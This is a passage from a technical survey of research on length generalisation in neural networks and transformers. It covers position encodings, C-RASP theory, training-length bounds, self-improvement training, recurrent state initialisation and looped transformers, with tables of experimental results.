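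The blocks learned to double only when training allowed few loops. With 7 to 8 loops for the largest training formulas, a block reached 100% on formulas with 500 variables. With 9 to 12 loops and the same learning rate, it reached only 68%. The extra loops presumably let it fit the training formulas with a slower method that didn't involve doubling, and that method ran out of loops on larger formulas.

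The layer should fail on systems of parity equations such as x + y + z = 1, where each variable is 0 or 1 and only the remainder after division by 2 matters. These systems are not computationally hard, since elimination solves them quickly. But the layer works by checking pairs of variables through a third, and such checks cannot distinguish some solvable systems from unsolvable ones. As predicted, the layer gave the same output for both. The proof covers layers that do not receive the variables' positions. Adding positions removes the theoretical obstacle, but the layer still got only 46% of its training instances right.

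### Family relations and a proof for every size

Mohsenvand also placed a cold block beside a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, whose parameters stayed fixed. The text consisted of statements such as "Maria Lopez is the mother of Tom Baker", and the question was whether one person was another's ancestor. The language model read the individual statements, and the cold block chained them together. After training on at most 16 statements, all six blocks answered every test question correctly at up to 1,000 statements. The language model alone performed at chance level with 64 or more statements.

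The comparison gives the block an advantage, because the system matched the names for it and pooled the model's readings of sentences with the same wording. Less regular text is much harder. On CLUTRR, a benchmark of family stories written by people, the combined system answered 64.6% of questions correctly, compared with 33.3% for the language model reasoning step by step. Given the stated relations directly, a block was right on 1,039 of 1,048 stories, so most of the combined system's errors came from reading the text.

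For the artificial statements, Mohsenvand proved that the trained blocks work at every size. Each block keeps only three bits per pair of names, so a finite table can describe its behaviour, and two computations on that table are enough for the proof.

The first computation rules out false "yes" answers. Every text for which the right answer is "no" corresponds to one small template with two kinds of people, the descendants of the first person in the question and everyone else. If the block answers "no" on the template, it answers "no" on all those texts. The second computation shows that whenever the block can join two halves of a chain, it can use the result as half of a longer chain. It therefore finds a chain of any length L within about log₂ L plus a constant number of loops.

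All 23 blocks that had learned the task passed, and the proof-checking program Lean confirmed nine of the proofs. The five blocks that had not learned it failed. One of these had answered 3,000 random tests correctly when it could run without a limit, but it was too slow to finish in the number of loops in use. The proofs assume that the language model has read the statements correctly, that nobody is their own ancestor, and that each question is about two different people. No such proof covers the CLRS-30 results.

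### Cost and remaining errors

Pair states require a lot of computation. With n items there are n² pairs and n candidates for each, so the work per loop grows as n³. Going from 64 items to 1,000 multiplies it by about 3,800. Depth-first search also needs about n loops, so its total work grows as n⁴. FloydNet has the same cubic complexity.

Mohsenvand tested a version that needs less computation because it keeps one state per item instead of one per pair. On 12 of the 30 tasks, including sorting, breadth-first search and Bellman–Ford, it came within half a percentage point of the pair version. On the other 18, it averaged 61.3%, compared with 97.4% for the pair version.

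Some of the remaining errors come from the training data. In the strong components task, the network must find groups of nodes that can all reach one another. It made most of its mistakes on groups in which several nodes have incoming edges from outside the group, which are rare in small graphs. Mohsenvand searched for small graphs on which three trained networks gave different answers and added these to the training set. This raised accuracy from 90.0% to 97.1%, almost as high as the 98.2% he got with graphs designed by hand.

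Other errors come from the layer or the training method. String matching needs a running count, but the cold block can pass on only comparisons. The layer could carry out the right calculation for finding the best search tree, but gradient descent did not find that calculation. The cold block also stayed near chance at deciding whether two line segments cross, which requires multiplying coordinates, while the general block scored 99.3%.

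### Approximation algorithms for NP-hard problems

For NP-hard problems, a network can instead follow a fast algorithm that finds approximate solutions. *Primal-Dual Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (He and Vitercik, 2025) applies this idea to three problems, including minimum vertex cover, where each node has a weight and the goal is to choose the set of nodes with the lowest total weight that includes at least one end of every edge.

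The algorithm divides each node's remaining weight equally among its uncovered edges. Each edge's charge is the smaller of the two shares it receives, and this charge is subtracted from the weight of both its endpoints. A node joins the cover when it has no weight left. Take a path A–B–C with weights 2, 3 and 4. The edge A–B receives 2 from A and 1.5 from B, and the edge B–C receives 1.5 from B and 4 from C. Both edges therefore have a charge of 1.5, B's weight falls to zero, and B alone covers both edges with a total weight of 3.

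The algorithm's cover never weighs more than twice the optimum. The charges on a chosen node's edges add up to its weight, and each edge has two ends, so the cover weighs at most twice the total charge. No cover can weigh less than the total charge, because it must include an end of every edge, and the charges at a node never exceed its weight. The factor of two is reached when a single edge joins two nodes of weight 1, because the algorithm chooses both nodes although one would be enough.

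He and Vitercik's network has one node for each node of the graph and one for each edge. It takes a minimum when it sends messages to the edges and a sum when it sends them back, matching the two calculations in the algorithm. They prove that with suitable parameters the network reproduces the algorithm exactly, and so has the same guarantee, but not that training finds those parameters.

They trained it on 1,000 graphs of 16 nodes each, using both the algorithm's intermediate steps and the optimal solution as targets. The table gives the weight of the network's cover divided by the weight of the algorithm's, so a value below 1 means the network did better.

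| Training targets | 16 nodes | 128 nodes | 1,024 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps and optimal solutions | 0.943 | 0.958 | 0.957 |
| Steps only | 0.995 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| Optimal solutions only | 1.142 | 1.099 | 1.095 |

A network trained only on the algorithm's steps almost matches the algorithm at every size. Adding optimal solutions for small graphs to the training data makes its covers about 4% lighter than the algorithm's, and this gain holds on graphs 64 times larger. In the single-edge example, the network would learn from these solutions to choose one node instead of two.

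The gain was less stable on other graphs and problems. On a type of random graph not used in training, it shrank from 4.5% at 16 nodes to 0.7% at 1,024. On the hitting set problem, a generalisation of vertex cover, the network was 1.1% better than the algorithm at 16 nodes and 2.7% worse at 1,024. All these figures compare the network with the algorithm, so they don't show how far either is from the optimum on large graphs. A user who needs the guarantee can also run the algorithm and keep the lighter of the two covers.

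## Which sequence tasks transformers carry to longer inputs

An ordinary transformer has no algorithm built in, and whether it can handle longer inputs depends heavily on the task. Majority and parity, two tasks that illustrate this, both take a string of 0s and 1s. The answer to majority is 1 if at least half the digits are 1s, and the answer to parity is 1 if the number of 1s is odd.

The majority task is to decide whether at least half the digits in a binary string are 1s. An attention layer that gives every digit the same weight computes the share of 1s, and the network then only has to compare that share with ½, whether the string has 10 digits or 1,000. Spreading attention thinly over a long input harms retrieval, but it does little harm here because the task needs an average.

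Parity, whether a string has an odd or even number of 1s, doesn't depend on a fixed threshold in the share of 1s. In a string of 10 digits, the answer switches ten times as that share rises from 0 to 1, and a share of 0.3 means three 1s, which is odd. In a string of 100 digits, it switches a hundred times, and a share of 0.3 means thirty 1s, which is even. A network trained on short strings has no examples of this finer pattern. It could avoid the problem by flipping a stored bit at every 1, but a transformer can't take one step per digit in a single pass because its number of layers is fixed.

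Samy Jelassi and colleagues found that transformers could copy strings longer than those in training if no symbol occurred twice, but failed on strings with repeats (reported in Izzo, Nichani and Lee, *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, 2025). Without repeats, the network can search the original for the symbol it has just written and write the one after it. When copying K Q B, for example, it finds Q and writes B. This rule works at every length. But in K Q B Q R, Q is followed by B in one place and R in another. The network could match the last two symbols instead of one, but longer strings also tend to contain longer repeated stretches, so two symbols may still not settle what comes next. The alternative to matching is to keep track of its position in the string.

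### Unseen positions in a sum

Attention compares items by their contents, so most transformers also need information about each item's position. Ordinary addition shows why this need causes trouble on longer inputs.

Suppose a transformer reads 347+285= and writes the sum as 0632, with a leading zero so that the answer always has one more digit than the inputs. The units digits of the two numbers, 7 and 5, are at positions 3 and 7. Just before the network writes the units digit of the sum, it is at position 11, so it has to look back 8 and 4 places. For 41347+20285=, the units digits are at positions 5 and 11 and the network is at position 17, so it has to look back 12 and 6 places. For n-digit numbers, the distances are 2n + 2 and n + 1.

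A network that has learned from three-digit sums to look back 8 and 4 places would use the wrong digits in the longer sum, adding a 2 from the middle of the second number to the leading 0 of its own answer. If the training set also contains one- and two-digit sums, the network can't rely on fixed distances, but training still never requires it to look back 12 places or includes a position above 12.

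Carries are a further difficulty. The network writes the leading digit first, and that digit can depend on every column to its right.

### How position encodings behave beyond the training length

A position encoding is the method by which a transformer receives information about order. The main kinds fail in different ways on longer inputs.

| Encoding | How position enters | Beyond the training length |
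|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute | The network adds a trained vector for each position to the item there | New positions have untrained vectors |
| Sinusoidal absolute | A fixed pattern of waves replaces the trained vectors | Every position has a pattern, but the network has no practice with the new ones |
| Rotary (RoPE) | Attention rotates the vectors it compares by angles proportional to their positions, so scores depend on distance | Longer distances give new angles |
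| Linear penalty (ALiBi) | Attention lowers each score in proportion to distance | Distant items get very little weight |
| Clipped relative (Shaw) | Each distance up to a limit has a trained vector | All distances above the limit share one vector |
| None (NoPE) | Each item attends only to itself and earlier items, which reveals some information about order | There are no new position values, but there are more items to attend to |
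| Digit markers | Digits with the same place value get the same marker | The matching rule stays the same, but markers for new places need training |

The rotary encoding formula works at any distance, but at longer distances it can still produce values that did not occur in training. It rotates pairs of coordinates, each at a different speed. A pair that turns by 0.01 radians per position turns by at most about 18° within 32 positions, but by up to 147° within 256. Training on 32 positions therefore covers only a small part of the range of angles needed for 256.

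Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared nine position encodings by training small transformers on inputs of size 8 to 32 and testing them on sizes up to 256. No encoding worked on every task. Sinusoidal encoding worked up to size 256 for looking up a symbol at a given address among the first 20 positions. Relative encodings succeeded at finding the previous occurrence of the last symbol and returning the symbol after it. Only networks with no position encoding succeeded at tracking brackets of one type nested to any depth.

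A plausible explanation is that an encoding works when the information it supplies stays the same as the input grows. The seventh position has the same index however long the input is, and the symbol following a match is always one place after it. Tracking one type of bracket requires counts rather than positions.

By the same reasoning, digit markers should suit addition. In 347+285=0632, the 7, the 5 and the final 2 would get the same marker, so the network could always match digits by their markers. Markers for longer numbers would still be untrained, but a designer can avoid this by starting the numbering at a random value in each training example. None of the nine encodings marks place value, and none enabled models to generalise binary addition to longer inputs in the standard layout. Altabaa and colleagues note that earlier researchers succeeded on addition by including place value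 in the position encoding.

### Tasks with short programs

In 2023, Hattie Zhou and colleagues proposed a more general rule, the RASP-L conjecture. Under this conjecture, transformers tend to generalise to longer inputs on tasks that a short RASP-L program can solve at every length. RASP-L is a programming language whose operations resemble what transformer layers can compute.

Much of the later theory uses a related language, C-RASP, in which counting is the only way to combine information from different positions. At each position, a program can count how many positions so far satisfy a condition, and then add, subtract and compare counts. To compute majority, it checks whether twice the number of 1s is at least the total number of digits. To recognise balanced brackets of one type, it checks that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones and that the two counts are equal at the end.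 Parity has no C-RASP program because the language cannot compute remainders.

In 2025, Xinting Huang and colleagues proved part of the conjecture for "limit transformers", idealised transformers that have no maximum input length and compute with limited precision. Their position information must either repeat with a fixed period or concern only nearby items. The proof assumes an idealised learner that receives the correct answer for every input up to length N and chooses the least complex transformer that fits them all. For every task that limit transformers can perform, there is some N beyond which the chosen transformer is correct at all lengths, because longer inputs eventually rule out every wrong candidate that is simple enough to be chosen. The theorem does not determine how large N must be.

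Chen and colleagues, whose learner also picks the simplest function that fits, bound N by the complexity of the target. For example, the rules "more than 50% of the digits are 1s" and "more than 51% are 1s" agree on every string of up to 50 digits and first differ on 51-digit strings with twenty-six 1s. If the 51% rule is correct, the learner needs strings of at least 51 digits, because until then it will choose the simpler 50% rule.

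One-layer programs check whether a × (number of 1s) − b × (length) is greater than d. If a, b and d are whole numbers of size at most T, a training length of order T² is enough for generalisation to longer inputs. For a class of two-layer programs that combine K such threshold checks, the bound on training length is T^O(K), which grows exponentially with K. Both results rely on the idealised assumptions of complete training data and unlimited computing time.

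For some classes of target, there is no computable bound on how long the training inputs must be for a model to generalise to longer ones. Chen and colleagues prove this for context-free grammars, which describe nested structures such as those in programming languages. If a computable bound existed, an algorithm could decide whether two grammars describe the same language by comparing them on every string up to that length, but no algorithm can decide this.

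### Short strings that stand in for long ones

Izzo and his co-authors bound the training length for limit transformers by replacing long strings with short ones. For every long string x, they construct a short string on which the target f and the learned model g each give nearly the same output as they do on x. If f and g nearly agree on all short strings, they must also nearly agree on x. For example, if both outputs depend only on the share of 1s, a ten-digit string with six 1s can replace a million-digit string with 600,000 1s.

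For one-layer networks, agreement to within ε on every string up to length N guarantees agreement to within a constant times ε at every length, provided N is of the order of the larger of

2^(p/γ) and L²Δ⁷S⁶τ²/ε².

Here p is the precision in bits, γ is the smallest non-zero gap between attention scores, and L measures the size of the parameters. Δ is the period of the position pattern, S is the number of different symbols, and τ is how far back the information about nearby items extends. Doubling Δ multiplies the second term by 128. These are upper bounds, so a much shorter training length may be enough.

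The theorem also assumes that the network multiplies its attention scores by the logarithm of the input length. Combined with rounding, this scaling makes attention on long inputs an exact average over the highest-scoring items.

In practice, people usually know a model's average error rather than its worst error. Izzo and colleagues prove a version for average error, but it requires short and long strings to have similar proportions of each symbol, and the guarantee weakens from ε to a constant times √ε. An average error of 0.01 on short strings could become an error of the order of 0.1 on long ones. Their bound for two-layer networks with unlimited precision grows exponentially with the size of some first-layer parameters.

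They then trained small transformers in the ordinary way. As the test strings got longer, the error levelled off instead of growing without limit. It levelled off at a lower value when the training strings were longer, and at a higher value when the task had a longer period, as the theory suggests. The experiments support the theory's trends but not its exact formula.

### A few long strings or many short ones

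A real training set contains only a sample of the possible strings, so its designer has to choose how long the strings are and how many to include. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) derive a bound that covers both in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*. They consider transformers of any depth that round every number to a fixed precision, have no position encoding and let each item attend only to earlier ones. The target must be a transformer of this kind, no larger than the one being trained.

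The main learner, Guess and Check, tries random parameters until it finds a set that fits all the training strings exactly. This is impractical for large networks, but it serves as a rough model of gradient descent because it is more likely to find functions that many parameter settings produce, and the same may be true of gradient descent.

With fixed precision, the network has only a limited number of distinguishable states. As it reads a string, it moves through a chain of these states and never returns to one it has left. Henry and his co-authors calculate an upper bound, C, on the length of this chain for the target and the learned network together. If the two networks agree on every string of up to C symbols, they agree on all strings.

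However, a random string of exactly C symbols is unlikely to go through the whole chain. One of their test tasks is to detect whether all 15 letters of an alphabet have appeared. Only about three in a million random strings of 15 letters contain all of them and so serve as positive examples, compared with about 60% of random strings of 50 letters.

The general bound has the same form. With N random strings of up to K symbols from an alphabet of s symbols, the error at any greater length is, with high probability, at most

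B / (N · a(K)),

where B depends on the sizes of the networks and a(K) is the probability of at least C successes in K trials that each succeed with probability 1/s. If s = 2 and C = 20, a(K) is about one in a million at K = 20 and 0.56 at K = 40. Doubling the length thus cuts the number of strings needed for the same guarantee by a factor of about 590,000. Once K is well above sC, further length helps little and more strings are a better use of the training budget.

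The trade-off also appeared with ordinary training. Henry and colleagues tested networks on strings five times as long as the training strings, keeping only runs that fitted the training data perfectly. Networks needed far fewer training strings when the strings were longer, and more complex targets required both longer strings and more of them. The size of the trained network mattered less than the bound suggests.

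The constants in the bound are too large to predict training lengths in practice. The bound also excludes some tasks on which transformers generalise to longer inputs, such as majority, which requires counts that no fixed precision can represent at every length. C-RASP can express majority, but Henry and colleagues cite a proof that no computable function of complexity can bound the training length for C-RASP programs beyond shallow ones.

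### Predictions compared with trained networks

All these guarantees assume the learner finds a function that fits the data, and Huang's and Chen's also assume it finds the simplest one. Gradient descent may not do either of these things. Altabaa and colleagues tested how well theories of this kind predict what trained transformers do.

The experiments covered 57 pairs of a task and a kind of attention, which was either limited to earlier items or covered the whole input. Each pair was tested with networks of three sizes and ten variants of attention: the nine position encodings and a version that gives every item equal weight. Each combination was trained from five random starts, for a total of 8,550 training runs.

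In the main comparison, a task counted as solved if at least one network with any of the nine encodings succeeded at every size tested up to 256. Success meant closing at least 90% of the gap between chance and perfect accuracy. The table compares the results with the simple prediction that transformers will generalise on exactly the tasks that have C-RASP programs.

| Task | C-RASP prediction | Solved up to size 256? |
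|---|---|---|
| Are all digits 1s, or is any digit a 1? | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes |
| Parity of the digits at two fixed positions, or whether both are 1s | Yes | Yes |
| Brackets of one type, any depth | Yes | Yes |
| Brackets of one or two types, limited depth | Yes | No |
| Find the previous occurrence of a symbol and return the next symbol | No | Yes |
| Repeat that lookup two or three times | No | No |
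| Parity of the whole string | No | No |
| Binary addition | No | No |
| Brackets of two types, any depth | No | No |
| Is a given edge in a list of edges? | No | No |
| Is there a path between two nodes? | No | No |

For 13 of 16 tasks, counting variants separately, C-RASP correctly predicted whether transformers would generalise to longer inputs. None of the other six theories did as well. Predicting failure for every task would have been correct for 10. A theory that assumes attention selects a single item also got 10 right. A theory that treats a transformer as a fixed-depth circuit that can count got only 8 right, because it predicts success on nearly every task.

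C-RASP's lead in the totals is also less secure than it appears, because its correct prediction for one type of bracket nested to any depth depends on a single successful run out of 135.

The lookup task shows a limitation of C-RASP, which can only count, whereas attention can search for an item by its content. Altabaa and colleagues prove that for some lookup tasks, a C-RASP program must grow exponentially with the length of the search key, while a single attention head needs to grow only in proportion to it. This limitation does not necessarily apply to Huang's wider class of limit transformers, which can also use information about nearby items.

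The failures on brackets of limited depth are harder to interpret. The network had to list every symbol that could legally come next at each of 2n + 1 points, and a string counted as correct only if all the lists were right. At n = 256, getting 90% of strings right requires about 99.98% accuracy at each point if errors are independent. Some of these failures may therefore come from compounding errors, which can't affect a task with one yes-or-no answer, such as majority. Failure after training on sizes up to 32 also can't refute a theorem that guarantees success only at some unknown training length.

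Some correct predictions of failure may also have been right for the wrong reason. C-RASP can't express a search through an unlimited list of edges, and the transformers did fail to check whether a given edge was in such a list. But one network design generalised to graphs of 256 nodes when the researchers put the question before the list and labelled every edge as a match or not. The original failure evidently came from training, not from a limit on what the network could represent.

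Parity seems to be similar. In a separate experiment with 65,536 training examples of 8 digits each, the networks reached only 50% to 59% accuracy on the training data itself. Hahn and Rofin's sensitivity theory, one of the seven in the comparison, offers an explanation. Flipping any digit of a 100-digit string changes its parity, whereas on average only about 8 of the 100 digits would change the majority if flipped. For functions as sensitive as parity, the parameter settings that work are isolated, and gradient descent has difficulty finding them. The theory was right on five of the six tasks it covers and wrong on binary addition.

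Success in small transformers also does not carry over to language models. Altabaa and colleagues tested five language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced. None solved the majority task on 128 digits without writing out its reasoning.

### State tracking at twice the training length

In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) studied a generalisation of parity. The network reads a series of whole numbers and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by m. Parity is the case m = 2. This is a simple form of state tracking, since the network only needs to remember a running remainder.

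Transformers trained by Ebrahimi's group learned the parity of 10-digit strings from 364 examples, although Altabaa's could not fit strings of 8 digits. Limited training probably contributed to that failure, since Altabaa's experiment used 2,048 training steps, while Ebrahimi's group allowed up to 250,000 per run and kept the best of 15 runs. But even Ebrahimi's transformers did not learn parity at 20 digits from final answers alone.

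On sequences twice as long as the longest in training, the transformers scored within a few percentage points of chance in every setting. In some settings they had not learned the task at the training length either, so those scores are not evidence about length generalisation. The failures were clearest when the transformers also learned to write out the running remainders after reading the whole input. With m = 5 and training sequences of up to 20 numbers, 1,700 examples were enough to learn the task at those lengths. At 40 numbers, even a transformer trained on far more examples got only about 1% of the way from chance to perfect accuracy.

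C-RASP correctly predicts failure when the network must give only the final remainder. Writing out each remainder makes the arithmetic easy, since each step adds one number to the previous remainder. But the network must also find that number in the input, and the number is further back in a longer sequence, as in ordinary addition.

The position encoding may explain much of this failure. The transformers followed the design of GPT-2, an early language model with a separate trained vector for each position. If they kept this feature, their vectors for positions beyond the training range were untrained, and the test can't distinguish poor state tracking from a poor position encoding.

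Ebrahimi and colleagues also made a measurement that does not depend on unseen positions. For m = 5, they compared the data one model needed to learn all lengths from 2 to 10 with the total needed by separate models for each length. When transformers wrote out the remainders, the separate models together needed 28% as much data as the joint model. This suggests that the transformers were learning a different method for each length, since a model that had learned one reusable step should have needed less data than the separate models combined.

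Two recurrent models shared what they learned across lengths when they received the correct remainder after every number, and they were almost perfect at twice the training length in nearly all of these settings. A longer sequence only requires them to repeat the same state update more times. But when they had to read the whole sequence before writing out the remainders, they also fell to near chance at twice the training length, probably because their fixed-size state could not hold the entire input.

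## Training methods that extend the range on sequences

Ebrahimi's transformers failed on longer sequences even when they wrote out every running remainder. Other uses of written steps have worked better, and several training methods extend a model's range without changing what it writes. Most of these methods expose the model to longer inputs or to the internal states that longer inputs produce, and they differ mainly in where that exposure comes from.

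### Writing out intermediate steps

*Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (Anil, Wu et al., 2022) compared two ways of teaching a language model a task. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters by training it further on examples. Prompting puts a few worked examples in the input without changing the parameters.

"Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models" (Anil et al., 2022) describes fine-tuning versions of LaMDA, a Google language model, to state the parity of strings of 10 to 21 digits, meaning whether the number of 1s is even or odd. The models had between 244 million and 64 billion parameters, and all of them failed on longer strings in much the same way. In another test, every string had 30 digits and only the number of 1s varied. Models trained on strings with 10 to 20 ones were perfect within that range and no better than chance outside it. They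 had apparently learned to count the 1s and link each count to an answer, so they had no answer for counts that never occurred in training.

Fine-tuning the models to write the running parity after each digit did not solve length generalisation. On strings longer than those in training, even the early steps were often wrong, so the failure was not just a build-up of errors. Padding all the strings to the same total length helped only partly, which suggests that unseen positions were not the whole cause.

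Prompting with written-out steps did better. Anil and colleagues described parity as a coin that a series of people either flip or leave alone, and gave a LaMDA model with 128 billion parameters a few short solved examples. The model followed the same template for up to 20 flips, with accuracy well above chance. The examples numbered each person's turn and gave the person's name, which may have helped the model find the next turn without relying on that turn's position. But the benefit depended on the task. The model was weak at tracking true-or-false variables through a short program, and including worked examples during fine-tuning made little difference there.

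### Borrowing range from a related task

A model can also learn to handle longer inputs on one task by training on a similar task at greater length. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on groups of tasks together. One task was reversed addition, in which the numbers and their sum start with the units digit, so the model can work out each carry before it needs it.

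| Main task and longest training input | Related task and longest training input |
|---|---|
| Reversed addition, 16 digits | Adding digits without carrying, and marking where carries occur, 32 digits |
| Reversed addition, 16 digits | Reversed subtraction, 32 digits |
| Reversed addition, 8 digits | Multiplying by 3 with written steps, 16 digits |
| Copying a string, 16 characters | Finding the character that follows a given piece of text, 32 characters |
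| Reversing a string and switching its upper and lower case, 16 characters | Each of these operations separately, 32 characters |
| Tracing a depth-first search in a maze, 32 nodes | Finding the shortest path in a maze, 64 nodes |

Models trained only on the main task did not generalise to longer inputs. When models were trained jointly on the main task and a longer related task, their range on the main task often matched their range on the related one. Long inputs alone were not enough, since reversed addition did not improve when the longer task was to copy the first of two numbers, and copying did not improve when the longer task was to reverse a string. In successful pairs, models also tended to use the same attention heads for both tasks, which is some evidence that the tasks shared a procedure.

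Transfer was best when the related task's training length was between half and twice the main task's. But it was unreliable. Some of the five training runs for each group failed even though they used the same data, and accuracy on the longer sums rose and fell sharply during training.

Ordinary text can apparently serve as a related task. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of the language model SmolLM-360M saved at different points in its original training. Later checkpoints generalised better to longer sums and larger mazes, although the model could not do reversed addition before fine-tuning.

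### Training on the model's own answers

Joint training still requires correct answers to a related task at the greater length. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement by having the model label the longer problems itself. The method works because a model trained on 16-digit sums is often still accurate at 17 digits.

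1. Train a model on correctly labelled problems up to some size, such as 16-digit sums.
2. Generate 50,000 problems that are one digit longer and use the model's answers as their labels.
3. If necessary, discard answers that are likely to be wrong.
4. Train the model on the old and new examples together, then return to step 2 with problems one digit longer.

Their main model was a standard transformer with 14 million parameters and no position encoding.

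| Task | Correct labels up to | Filter | Range reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed addition | 16 digits | None | 100 digits, almost perfect |
| Copying or reversing a string | 10 characters | None | 120 characters |
| Ordinary addition | 10 digits | Length | 70 digits, above 98% |
| Multiplication with written steps | 5 × 5 digits | Length and voting | 9 × 9 digits, almost perfect |
| Shortest path in a maze | 9 steps | Voting | About 30 steps |

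Errors can accumulate because each model trains on the previous model's answers, including the wrong ones. Going from 16 to 100 digits, one digit at a time, takes 84 rounds. If each round reduced accuracy by 1%, 43% of the answers would be right at the end. Lee and colleagues call this collapse an error avalanche. Without a filter, accuracy on ordinary addition collapsed within ten rounds, and accuracy on 6 × 6-digit multiplication was 13.7% after seven.

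The length filter discards answers that are much shorter than the longest in the same batch, because the models' most common mistake on long problems was to leave out digits or steps. The voting filter uses five models trained from different random starts and keeps an answer only if at least four of them agree on it. When multiplying a five-digit number by a six-digit number, the individual models averaged 31% accuracy, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the vote were correct.

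A filter does not have to remove every error. When Lee and colleagues added wrong labels, training still worked up to a certain share of them, which was larger after 20 rounds than after five. Missing digits and small changes did more damage than random numbers of the right length, presumably because a model can learn a consistent mistake as if it were a rule. A filter must therefore keep errors rare and prevent the remaining ones from following a pattern. Voting can't remove a mistake that all five models make. It could also discard most of the hard cases, such as sums with long carries, because the models are more likely to disagree on them.

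The method needs correct labels only for small problems, so it could help when large ones take too long to solve. In these experiments, though, a computer could have produced every label quickly. The mazes also have no loops, so only one route between any two points never visits a place twice. Checking each move and the endpoint of such a route therefore proves that it is the shortest. In a road network, the same check would prove only that the route is valid.

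For NP-hard problems, Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster's theorem about fast generators would also limit any fast procedure whose filter guaranteed correct labels. A voting filter avoids this limit only because some of its labels may be wrong.

### Starting recurrent models from varied states

A recurrent model can fail on a long text because its internal state takes values that never occurred in training. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu call this the unexplored-states hypothesis. In the models they study, the state h changes with each new token x according to

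hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ,

where Aₜ controls how much of the old state remains and Bₜ controls what the new token adds. Training normally starts from a state of zero.

Suppose the state is a single number, and each token multiplies it by A = 0.9999 and then adds 1. After 2,048 tokens the state is about 1,850, and after 8,192 it is about 5,590. A model trained on texts of 2,048 tokens has never had to make predictions from the larger value. Something similar happens in Mamba-2, a recurrent language model. In its 130-million-parameter version, the spread of the state's values was almost twice as large at 8,192 tokens as at the training length of 2,048.

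The remedy is to start some training sequences from a nonzero state, so that the model can learn from short texts to handle the states that arise late in long ones. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu tried four kinds of starting state on trained Mamba-2 models. The table shows how 100 further training steps, about 0.02% of the original training budget, affected performance on texts of up to 32,000 tokens.

| Starting state | 370 million parameters | 780 million | 1.3 billion |
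|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Slight improvement | Failed | Failed |
| Noise with the average and spread of real final states | Large improvement | Large improvement | Failed |
| Final state from a different text | Worked | Worked | Worked |
| Final state from the previous part of the same text | Worked | Worked | Worked |

The starting states that resembled real ones worked best, as the hypothesis predicts. The third method worked about as well as the fourth, so the model did not need to train on consecutive parts of a long text. After 500 steps of training, about 0.1% of the original training budget, models trained on 2,000-token texts kept their prediction quality on texts of up to 128,000 tokens.

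A model can predict a long text well while using only the last 2,000 tokens, so Buitrago Ruiz and Gu also tested tasks that depend on distant information. After fine-tuning on 2,048-token inputs with the matched noise, the 780-million-parameter model could find a five-digit number anywhere in 256,000 tokens. Copying remained difficult. A small model trained on strings of 50 to 100 tokens copied 27% of the tokens correctly at length 300, and 47% when its training used the final states of other sequences as starting states. Varied starting states train a model to work with unfamiliar states, but they do not increase how much information a state of fixed size can hold.

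### Repeating one block

A looped transformer applies the same block repeatedly, so it can take more steps on a longer input without new parameters. In *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024), Fan, Du and colleagues set the number of loops according to the input. Their models generalised well to longer inputs on tasks that can be solved by repeating a known sequence of steps.

*What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) compares one looped block with an ordinary seven-layer transformer. Each model tracks the contents of several slots through a series of swaps. The looped model ran one loop per swap, and the two models used about the same computation on training inputs. Both test ranges in the table are beyond the training lengths.

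| Number of swaps | Looped: all slots right | Seven layers: all slots right | Looped: share of slots right | Seven layers: share of slots right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11–19 | 90.6% | 28.1% | 97.5% | 53.9% |
| 20–40 | 4.6% | 0.0% | 36.1% | 20.2% |

The looped model's advantage disappeared at 40 to 80 swaps. Its lead at 11 to 19 swaps may come partly from extra computation, since it ran up to 19 loops while the other model had seven layers.

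Sharing parameters may also affect what a model learns. In *What Makes Looped Transformers Perform Better Than Non-Recursive Ones*, Gong, Liu and Teng (2025) trained two models to predict the last symbol of a short sequence: a single attention layer and a version that repeated the layer three times. Both learned the common, simple sequences quickly. The single layer stopped improving early on the rarer, more complex ones, while the looped version's accuracy on them rose from 44.65% to 54.72% later in training.

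Gong and colleagues conjecture that looping keeps training from stalling by changing the error surface. A model with three separate layers had an error surface like that of the single layer, so depth alone does not explain the difference. They report that the looped model did better on longer sequences, but the link between the error surface and length generalisation is still a hypothesis.

*Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) examines how a looped model continues past its training length. The model was trained to follow chains of up to 12 relations from one entity to the next. One version kept the current entity in a fixed place and used an internal cue to move to the next relation in each loop. It still moved correctly on chains of 15. Replacing the part of the state that marks a relation as used reduced accuracy at the fourteenth relation of a chain of 20 to 9.4%, so the model depended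 on this cue beyond its training lengths.

Adding loops does not always help, as the drift in Mohsenvand's networks showed. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) proves limits on how far a trained looped model can extrapolate when deciding which nodes of a graph are connected. After L loops, the model can detect connections between nodes up to 3ᴸ steps apart, or 81 steps after four loops. But the learned update that spreads information further with each loop also determines when extra loops start to cause errors.

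### Longer routes on maps the model can read

Tong, Ye and colleagues (*Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, 2026) tested a transformer on new maps and on longer routes to separate the effects of length and novelty. They first trained it on ten million random walks through all the maps, so that it learned which places were next to each other. They then fine-tuned it on shortest routes of up to 20 steps on one map of 2,000 places. Given a start and a destination, it had to write the route directly as a series of compass directions.

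The model found over 90% of shortest routes of up to 20 steps on maps where it had never seen a shortest route. Success fell steeply on longer routes, both on new maps and on the training map. Unseen positions are unlikely to be the main reason, because the random walks it trained on were much longer than the routes.

To check whether errors were simply compounding, Tong and colleagues split each long route into two halves short enough to fall within the training range and tested the model on each half separately.

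| Route length | Both halves right | Whole route right | Whole route right when both halves were |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21–30 steps | 84.6% | 77.4% | 81.1% |
| 31–40 steps | 79.6% | 53.0% | 58.9% |

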